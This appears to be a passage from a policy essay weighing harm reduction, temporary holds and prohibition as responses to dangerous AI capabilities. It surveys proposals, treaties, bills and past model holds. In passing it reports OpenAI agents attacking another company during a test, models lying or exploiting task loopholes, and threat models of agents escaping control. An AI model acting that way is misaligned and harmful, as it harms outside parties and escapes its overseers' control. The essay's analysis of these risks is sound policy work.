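The comparison is weaker when it comes to who gets hurt. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, whereas one person misusing an AI model may harm thousands who have never used it. British ministers in 1988 did also worry about drug users' sexual partners and babies. But a needle infects one person at a time, so a health service can intervene between infections, while a computer worm may spread too fast for anyone to intervene.

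Needle exchanges also depend on cooperation. People who inject drugs want to avoid HIV and will often accept help, but someone planning to black out a city wants the damage, so offering them a safer method would achieve little. Harm reduction for AI therefore has to work mainly through potential victims and the companies that supply what an attacker needs.

Another difference, which critics of harm reduction could make more of, is that people were already injecting drugs in 1988, while the spread of an AI capability is still a forecast. A government that acts on that forecast too early may abandon a restriction that would have worked, so the case for harm reduction needs an argument that the capability will spread.

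### Toner's argument from falling costs

Toner makes such an argument. She agrees with her opponents that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some people will try, and that society cannot reliably stop them at present. But she does not think strict, indefinite nonproliferation, of the kind Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose, is the way to manage the danger. She argues that as the cost of reaching a given capability falls, more people can build or run a model good enough for an attack. A restriction has to cover all of them, so it becomes more invasive and easier to evade. She therefore wants governments to use the adaptation buffer to prepare while it lasts.

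There is good evidence that costs fall in this way. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that the computing used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every 8.4 months. Over two years, that alone would cut the computation needed about sevenfold, and cheaper hardware would lower the cost further. He also cites a projection that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in five years, which a small criminal group could afford. Kembery warns that progress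 could reach an unknown limit, but the trend would have to slow a great deal before a lasting restriction became easy to enforce.

Restrictions become this invasive only with time. In the month after a company first reaches a capability, a restriction may apply to one or two developers and intrude on hardly anybody. Toner's argument is therefore against permanent restriction and is compatible with a hold. She values the current practice of companies keeping their most advanced models private, with openly available equivalents following months or years later. She also says her view is not very different from that of people who want to delay open releases of new capabilities by a year or two.

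Besides delay, the only other way to lengthen the adaptation buffer is to forecast the capability sooner, which restricts nobody. Toner gives the example of tests that measure how much a model helps people to make bioweapons. Because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, she judged that the buffer for this capability had already begun, before the capability had clearly arrived.

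She suggests how governments might use the time, though she disclaims expertise in both cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness. They could help infrastructure companies rework their security against cyberattacks, and encourage software firms to build new AI abilities into defensive products before attackers can get them. They could prepare for pandemics by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in antivirals that work on many viruses. Much of this doesn't require advanced AI, and much of it would be worth doing anyway.

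Toner does not promise that this will be enough. If several new threats, economic disruption and a geopolitical crisis all arrived within a few years, she would doubt society's ability to cope. A single threat could also develop faster than the defences. Somebody might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and the buffer would then end before anyone knew it had begun. She is even less hopeful about loss of control, because people have no experience of living with machines more capable than themselves, whereas they have often had to adapt to dangerous tools in the wrong hands.

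### Adaptation after a capability has spread

To explain adaptation, Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Holding policies act on the first two stages, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three. They compare this to climate policy, in which a country can cut its emissions and also build for a warmer climate.

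One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid.

| Kind of measure | What it reduces | Examples for an attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders |
| Defence | Initial harm, once an attack begins | AI tools that find and repair flaws; networks for sharing warnings |
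| Remedy | Wider effects, once an attack succeeds | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |

An invented example shows why they want all three. Suppose a country faces nine attacks a year, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, and each successful attack does $100 million of damage. The expected damage is 9 × 0.3 × 100 = $270 million a year. If avoidance cuts the number of attacks by a third, defence cuts the chance of success by a third, and remedies cut the damage from each success by a third, the expected damage falls to 6 × 0.2 × 67, or about $80 million. Together, the three modest measures reduce the expected damage by 70 per cent because their effects multiply. The British researchers of 1987 had hoped for a similar effect from their many small gains.

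To adapt, a society has to identify the risks, choose its responses, carry them out, measure whether they worked, and repeat the cycle as the technology changes. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this "resilience". They recommend staged release because it gives people more time to adapt, and they present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI.

Unlike Toner, they extend the method to loss of control, but they consider a gradual form of it, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI because doing so seems efficient. Laws that require a human to approve certain decisions could help with that, but it is harder to see how such laws would help with a swarm of agents that breaks out of a test.

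### Resilience as an alternative to nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose restriction more firmly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation is likely to make society less safe. Limiting powerful models to a few suppliers would leave many products with the same flaws, as Windows computers had when worms spread through them in the 2000s. Only those suppliers' researchers could study the most capable models. And a society that relied on restriction would be poorly prepared if someone stole a model's weights.

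Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can build a model that refuses all misuse. An attacker can divide a campaign of fraudulent emails into steps that are innocent on their own, such as collecting public information or drafting a persuasive message, and the model has no information about how the attacker combines them. Giving the model more information about its users might help it detect malicious intent, but would create new opportunities to steal their data. They would rely more on defences that work whether a person or a model wrote the email, such as spam filters, browser warnings and staff training.

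Their broad programme for resilience includes protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts into government, setting up early warning systems, and encouraging defenders to adopt AI. They expect these measures to help regardless of what AI turns out to be. They would also promote competition and open-weight models, but more cautiously, because they recognise that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

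Much of their argument depends on the view that AI will change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they acknowledge that attackers do not face this delay. Slow adoption is reassuring about jobs, but it makes resilience harder, because a hospital needs budgets, suppliers and trained staff before it can use AI to protect itself, while a criminal needs only the model.

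Kapoor and Narayanan answer that defenders have coped before. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders came to rely on these tools, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that security was far from painless on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The precedent is fair for finding flaws, but weaker for a model that also writes the attack and carries it out unaided, which the older tools left largely to people.

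The Hugging Face break-in raises a different difficulty. *AI as Normal Technology*, published before the break-in, treats catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, partly on the grounds that a badly behaved system would fail in less important settings before anyone trusted it in more important ones. OpenAI's agents did misbehave in a test, but they attacked another company during that test.

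### When government action is "extraordinary"

The later essay also offers a test for restrictions, written in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this as a matter of degree. Government action is more extraordinary if:

- it restricts an activity because of harms that people expect, with no demonstrated harm, especially if a less restrictive remedy is available;
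- it limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as developers whose tools someone else misuses;
- it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through emergency powers.

An action that meets more of these criteria needs a stronger justification. Voluntary government testing before release meets few of them, and they think it could give defenders useful time if done well. They consider export controls on chips a modest step. A licensing system that let officials decide which models anyone could publish would meet many more, and they fear that a government committed to nonproliferation would eventually need one. The United States once tried to restrict encryption software, arguing that criminals would use it. It later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

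By this test, a developer's own decision to delay a model raises no objection, since no government is involved. Amodei's proposal that authorities be able to block a release would be precautionary and would burden developers, but a legislature would have approved it. The test is less helpful about how much stronger the justification must be when the expected harm is very large. Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible with fraud, but with a new pathogen it means waiting until the disaster has happened.

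### Harms that allow no second try

Health services could pilot needle exchanges and correct mistakes before expanding them, but an engineered pandemic would give society no such chance to learn. Bernardi and colleagues concede that rapid AI progress could be especially troublesome where a harm is permanent and starts before society has adapted.

In the invented example of infrastructure attacks, cutting attempts from nine to six a year and the chance of success from 30 to 20 per cent greatly reduces expected damage, but the chance of at least one successful attack in a year falls only from 96 to 74 per cent. That is a worthwhile improvement for blackouts. When a single attack could kill millions, however, the chance of a first success matters most, and merely good measures leave that chance too high. Attempts to cause a pandemic would presumably be far rarer, but the same reasoning applies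 over a longer period.

A harm reducer can reply that adaptation can begin before an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a bioweapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can track dangerous materials, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. This reply is good as long as the controls are hard to get around. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they go further and write that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the information is already online. That underrates what a model might add, since a capable one may be able to diagnose a novice's failed experiment, which a web page cannot do.

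For harms of this kind, it is better to adapt and also to hold for longer, even though this blocks more legitimate use. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* predicts that the case for restricting the highest-risk systems will strengthen as the potential harms become more severe. Falling costs still limit how long such a hold can last, which makes it more urgent to build the defences.

### Slow defences and unwilling payers

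Defences may also take longer to build than the buffer lasts. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Kapoor and Narayanan say publicly available AI models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They describe schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and doubt that the US government can organise the necessary work. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a restriction may require only an order from the president.

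This is a serious objection to harm reduction as a complete policy, but it is almost as strong an objection to holding. If a hospital needs five years to replace its software and rivals need six months to match a model, a hold will end with the hospital still exposed. Harm reduction can at least partly succeed, since a hospital that has backed up its records and separated its medical equipment from the internet is safer even with old software. Only a prohibition that rivals also observed would give the hospital the five years it needs.

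Critics also object that harm reduction is unfair. Developers profit from a capability, while hospitals, schools and taxpayers pay to protect themselves from it, although nobody asked them whether they wanted the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage of resilience that it imposes no costs on AI companies, but this is what the critics object to. A company that expects others to deal with the harm may also have less reason to delay a dangerous release. The finding that needle exchanges did not increase drug use does little to answer this concern, because an AI company's decision to release a model is a commercial one.

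Compensation and public funding can meet part of this objection. Governments could tax or charge developers to pay for defences, much like the tax in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and the compensation that Bernardi and colleagues suggest would spread the cost of attacks. Restrictions also impose losses on people who did not agree to them, including every researcher who loses a useful tool because a few people would misuse it. But compensation is not consent, and no payment is adequate for a death. The objection is stronger when the possible harm is graver, so it too favours holding most strongly for the worst capabilities.

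### The first six months of a cyber-capable model

Suppose a developer has a model like Astra, which can find and exploit flaws in well-protected software unaided, and expects others to publish a comparable model in about six months. A harm reducer could build a programme from measures suggested by Toner, Bernardi and colleagues, and Kapoor and Narayanan, with the others' expected publication date as its deadline.

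In the first month, the developer would keep the model from the public but give it to the people who maintain widely used operating systems, browsers and network equipment, since one repair to any of these products protects millions of users. The government would warn operators of important services what kinds of attack to expect and how soon, and would set up a channel for them to share reports of attacks.

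From the second month to the fourth, the work would focus on organisations that cannot defend themselves. Publicly funded teams would use the model to search for weaknesses in hospitals, schools, power companies and local governments. They would also help fix the flaws they found, because a hospital with no security staff could do little with a list of them. Rewards for reporting flaws would extend beyond technology companies' products. The developer could contribute to the cost.

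In the fifth month, the teams would concentrate on what nobody could repair in time. They would disconnect vulnerable equipment from the internet where possible, check that backups worked, and rehearse restoring power and running a hospital ward with paper records. Officials would judge progress by the number of systems patched and how quickly services could recover.

By the sixth month, the developer would be widening access in stages, with monitoring and a way to cut off abusive accounts. The harm reducer would extend the hold if rivals had fallen behind schedule and extra weeks would protect more systems. If a comparable open-weight model was about to appear, she would let the hold end even though some hospitals were still unpatched, and keep the repair teams working.

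## The case for prohibition: no development until safety is shown

When the six-month programme ends, some hospitals lose their protection because somebody else has published a similar model. Harm reducers accept this as a limit on what policy can do. Supporters of prohibition think instead that governments could stop a dangerous capability from spreading if they chose to, and that nobody should develop or use one until its developer has met a demanding safety standard.

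Most of the recent proposals would forbid anyone to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Others would let states and companies build powerful models but keep them away from terrorists. Bans on particular uses are narrower. The EU's AI Act, for example, forbids certain kinds of social scoring, regardless of the model used.

A ban on a use normally has no release condition, because lawmakers object to the practice itself, however well it is engineered. Restrictions aimed at terrorists have no natural end either. Proposals to ban superintelligence differ on whether the ban could end. A bill before the US Congress, which Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would make the ban permanent. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asked for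 a prohibition until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control.

The Statement calls for a holding policy, though probably a very long one, because it sets conditions for lifting the ban. The second condition is public support, so the ban would continue if the public refused a system that every scientist considered safe. Many supporters would be content with that, since they think people should have a say in whether anyone builds such a system.

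### Why prohibitionists reject short holds

A hold that begins at a capability threshold puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, because the developer may carry on until a test reveals a danger. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes reversing this for the most powerful systems, requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they build it.

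Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers build 100 models, ten of which would cause a catastrophe. If regulators have to prove danger, and their tests catch eight of the ten, developers release 90 safe models and two catastrophic ones. If developers have to prove safety, which is difficult, perhaps only 30 safe models pass, along with an average of 0.1 catastrophic ones. The stricter rule gives up 60 safe models to avoid 1.9 catastrophic ones, which is worthwhile if a catastrophic model does more than about 32 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Human extinction easily meets that test, while a wave of online fraud probably doesn't, so the case for requiring developers to prove safety is much stronger for superintelligence than for most misuse.

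Prohibitionists also expect commercial pressure to end holds too early. Aguirre warns that once a company has spent heavily on a system, it will face enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to leak or steal it. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office notes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each promised to stop or delay development if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and complains that none had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. That was too harsh even when the statement appeared on 3 September, since OpenAI had paused for two weeks in August. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, so the pause does little to answer the complaint.

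The remaining argument is that short holds work better against misuse than against loss of control. A few months may be enough to repair widely used software, but protection against a superintelligent system with its own aims would have to come from alignment research, and nobody knows how long that will take. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. They note that developers have failed at much easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks.

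Some developers hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to create. The plan also works only if the systems are already aligned, or if people can get useful work out of misaligned ones. These points show that the plan might fail, not that it probably will. That is enough for prohibitionists, because they think the developer must prove that the plan would work.

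Scher and colleagues object to harm reduction on similar grounds. They argue that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker, and that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may be ahead for a while. Superintelligence could also make new kinds of weapon possible. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology would be catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. Their examples don't justify that much confidence, but their warning about a period when attackers are ahead is sound, and Toner makes much the same point.

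### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues describe what they think it would take to prevent superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. An Executive Council, at first made up of those two, would govern it. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years.

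The agreement would limit training runs by the total number of operations they use:

- Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need no permission.
- Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring.
- Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal.

The upper limit is low enough to prohibit training another model like DeepSeek-R1 with the same methods. That Chinese model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. Scher and colleagues favour a low limit because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. People could still use existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

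Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that cost about $30,000 each in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but only two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. A small group could therefore exceed the lower limit in secret, but would struggle to exceed the upper one.

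This protection would weaken as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, then in a little over four years a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would produce a model as good as one that takes 10<sup>24</sup> today. The 16 unmonitored chips could train it in two weeks. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced it about sevenfold. They therefore want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, though they acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

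Intelligence agencies and police would verify compliance by looking for existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would work, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls for the chips.

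Research is harder to monitor than chips, but Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them and run whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. The coalition would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions at first, and could then disrupt a project by other means.

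The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- alignment researchers have successfully solved problems in their field over a period of years;
- experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation exist;
- a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to do the development.

These conditions make the draft a long holding policy, but they leave much undecided. Scher and colleagues do not say how much expert agreement would be enough, and they suggest that leaders might also require solutions to unemployment or concentrated power. In practice, the American and Chinese governments would largely decide how long the halt lasted. They might end it too early if they came to fear a secret project elsewhere more than the risks of building superintelligence themselves.

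Scher and colleagues believed that their 2025 draft would be technically sufficient if adopted immediately. But they warned that if developers had already trained a system that could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to limit training and also control how people used existing models, which would be more invasive. By Amodei's account, AI systems were already helping to build their successors in 2026, so the draft may need stricter controls by the time any government is willing to sign it.

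### Aguirre's higher limits

Aguirre's plan in Keep the Future Human would allow much more. He does not propose a general ban on AI research. He would start with a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations on the total computation behind a model's output, a thousand times MIRI's upper limit. He would also limit how fast a system could run, starting at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, roughly the peak output of 100,000 H100s. The speed limit matters because a developer can make a trained model more capable by letting it do more computation on each task.

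Much of the enforcement would be built into the hardware. A chip could check its own location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a set amount of computation until a regulator renewed its licence. The regulator could then turn off a model by not renewing the licence. Aguirre thinks only a handful of companies would need to cooperate, because so few make and operate advanced AI chips.

For systems short of superintelligence, he relies at first on legal liability. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at the same time. Developers of such systems would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and in some cases individuals could face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was reliably controllable or lacked one of the three properties, as a self-driving car lacks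 generality.

Aguirre hopes this would persuade companies not to build fully general AI until they could make it safe. But liability is a weak deterrent against the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. Aguirre recognises that liability is not the right tool for large-scale risks. He wants licensing to follow, with developers of the most powerful systems giving quantitative safety guarantees before they begin development.

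### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, don't ask the major powers to stop building AI. They expect these countries to compete, and think that fear of sabotage will restrain them, because a country could hack or even bomb a rival's data centre to stop a project that threatened it. But all countries have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, so they propose a programme based on controls over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons:

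- *Compute security.* Governments track advanced chips, monitor shipments and stop smuggling. Chips could report their locations.
- *Information security.* Developers protect model weights from theft, including by their own employees.
- *AI security.* Developers add safeguards that detect and block malicious requests, much as companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse orders for known pathogens.

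A group that wanted help engineering a virus would find it hard to obtain the chips to train a model, steal a finished one or get answers from a commercial service. These barriers are stronger together than any one is alone, but a sufficiently capable open-weight model would let the group avoid most of them. Running such a model would take far fewer chips than training one.

The case for making these restrictions permanent is that the ability to design pathogens would still be dangerous in terrorists' hands after a year or two. A hold could end once defences had caught up, but defences against some pathogens might never catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the hardest problems are political. Engineers can update a chip's software so that it reports its location, but governments also have to tell one another about suspicious shipments and verify that obsolete chips are no longer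 in use.

Toner's argument about falling costs is a strong objection to this programme, which could work well at first but fail as a permanent policy. MIRI's draft addresses this problem by banning the research that makes capabilities cheaper, but such a ban is far more intrusive than tracking chips.

### Enforcement and surveillance

A ban needs some way to stop a country that breaks it openly. A government that joined MIRI's draft agreement could still expel the inspectors, take over a monitored data centre and start training. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the coalition had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, leaving other countries plenty of time to intervene. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI, so the agreement depends heavily on whether its members would act quickly, and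 perhaps use force, against one of their own. China and the United States would be particularly hard to punish.

Critics also fear surveillance. Aguirre replies that his limits would affect only a few companies and large clusters of chips, and that regulators could check compliance without seeing anyone's data or models. That is reasonable for now, but he acknowledges that as chips become faster, the same limits will cover smaller clusters and perhaps eventually individual processors.

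Scher and colleagues cannot give this reply, because their plan requires physical inspections and interviews with researchers from the start. They admit that a government could abuse these powers but argue that the alternative is worse, since between one and ten people might end up controlling the powers of an aligned superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. A reader who thinks it is remote or impossible will see a definite loss of freedom and privacy in exchange for protection against something that may never happen.

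### Lost benefits

A ban would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses to industry and financial markets and the end of America's technological lead. They reply that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and that governments impose strict safety measures against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

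The 10 per cent figure is less settled than this suggests. In a 2023 survey they cite, only 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would justify great sacrifices. But a halt of several decades would cause far more deaths through delayed treatments than a hold of several months. Allowing specialised medical AI would prevent some of these deaths, though it is hard to predict how many.

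### States that do not join

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites the record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The article says American promises to defend allies did more than the treaty to limit the number. It also says it is too late to stop AI hacking tools from spreading, because Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model to attack Taiwanese government websites.

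The attacks on Taiwan are good evidence against a plan to keep today's hacking tools from spreading, but weak evidence about whether governments could prevent superintelligence, which nobody has built. The treaty's record is more relevant. Four new nuclear states in more than half a century may be a respectable result for nuclear weapons, but a similar record would be a complete failure for a ban on superintelligence, since prohibitionists believe a single project anywhere could endanger everyone. Scher and colleagues would use export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed out, and expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all of them. This is plausible for most countries, but the ban has to include every country capable of building superintelligence.

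### Whether the nuclear model fits AI

Horowitz and Kahn make a more fundamental objection in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways:

- *It has far more uses.* Most are commercial, and AI is not itself a weapon.
- *It has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium.* A few companies dominate the production of advanced chips, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them to China, Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Anyone can also copy a finished model.
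- *Its value rises gradually with performance.* Even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the usefulness of an AI system depends on how good it is.

They argue that the nuclear system works partly as a cartel, because a few suppliers control materials that everyone else needs. Without an equivalent for AI, export controls only delay competitors, and governments then have to decide how to use the delay. They would rather use existing regulators and international standards, modeled on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

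This argument is strong against a permanent nonproliferation programme of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but weaker against a ban on superintelligence. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make its value more like that of a nuclear weapon, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. MIRI's draft would restrict algorithmic research as well as chips. Horowitz and Kahn's example of the Food and Drug Administration also partly supports prohibitionists, because the agency bars companies from selling a new drug until they have shown it is safe and effective. A regulator can likewise require AI developers to prove safety without treating AI as a weapon.

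### Bills and lawsuits in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders's March bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from AI. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

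The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would generally cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. A government could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts unfilled. Taken literally, the rule against modification would stop a developer from retraining a model to repair its safeguards.

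After the pause, companies would need government approval to deploy advanced models. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, reports that the department could order companies to disconnect or disable dangerous systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The sponsors have already changed their definition of superintelligence. Their early September summary included any system that matched human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes some existing models. The definition in their 23 September announcement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human abilities in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The change matters because the ban is permanent and the bill directs the new department to supervise the destruction of any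 superintelligence.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that Democrats won both chambers in November. Their win improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but President Trump could still veto it, and his administration has rejected mandatory licensing of new models.

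On 12 November, four nonprofit groups filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, as CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reported. The groups argue that the companies are violating California's law against unfair business practices, partly by creating a public nuisance. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the groups want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its current best model. The groups' evidence includes Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

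Phil Aroneanu, who heads one of the groups, says in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* that the freeze should last until the technology is under control and the public has a say in its future. The Statement on Superintelligence sets similar conditions. But the order would bind only five companies, so Chinese developers and other American ones could continue, and a judge would have to decide what makes one model more capable than another.

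State governments have sought narrower restrictions, all on OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the judge had not yet ruled. In October, eight other states sought an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI could ensure they were aligned with human values. Such an order would put the burden of proof on OpenAI, which could not meet it for many years if Scher and colleagues are right about the state of alignment research.

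## What happened when models were held back, 2019 to 2026

While campaigners were asking courts and legislatures to stop AI development, developers and the US government were already holding back individual models. Nearly all of these holds date from 2026, and most lasted weeks or months. They show whether those who impose a hold say in advance what would end it, and whether they then end it for that reason.

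### GPT-2 and the first Claude

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the team that built it. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or automate spam. It promised to discuss the policy publicly again in six months, but named no test result or event that would lead it to release the full model.

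In May 2019, OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with research partners. It said later releases would depend on how easily people could use each size, any evidence of misuse, and how soon others were likely to publish something similar. It released a version with 774 million parameters on 20 August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

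Meanwhile, other people were reproducing the model. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said that he had trained his own full-size version, but he decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's hold therefore restricted access to little more than its own copy during its last eleven weeks.

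When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in one survey rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, which the company thought too low for the detector to be used alone.

OpenAI at least published its reasons for ending the hold, but the lack of misuse is hard to interpret. Staged release may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The second explanation is more plausible, since Gokaslan and Cohen's copy had been freely available for eleven weeks without visible trouble.

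Anthropic's first hold was private. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the first Claude, and Amodei decided to continue safety testing instead of releasing it, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*. He worried about the model's effects and wanted to avoid starting a race to build more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude to customers in March 2023.

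The magazine estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei said he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". A hold meant to prevent a race loses its purpose as soon as one competitor releases a similar product.

### Restricted models in the spring of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and restricted it to vetted organisations. US agencies and private companies used it to find and repair flaws, according to Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site that summarised a report in TIME. That month OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-Rosalind, a model for biotechnology and the life sciences that it announced on 16 April.

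The case for restriction was clearer for hacking than for biology. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, told TIME that testers can easily measure a cyber threat by seeing whether the model breaks into existing systems. A biological attack involves more steps and takes longer, so it was less clear that a public release of GPT-Rosalind would do any harm. TIME could not establish why OpenAI had restricted that model in particular.

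An OpenAI spokesperson said that vetting users let the company supply more capable systems sooner while managing the risk. That is reasonable if OpenAI would otherwise have kept the model entirely private, but a biologist who failed the vetting would still have had to wait for access.

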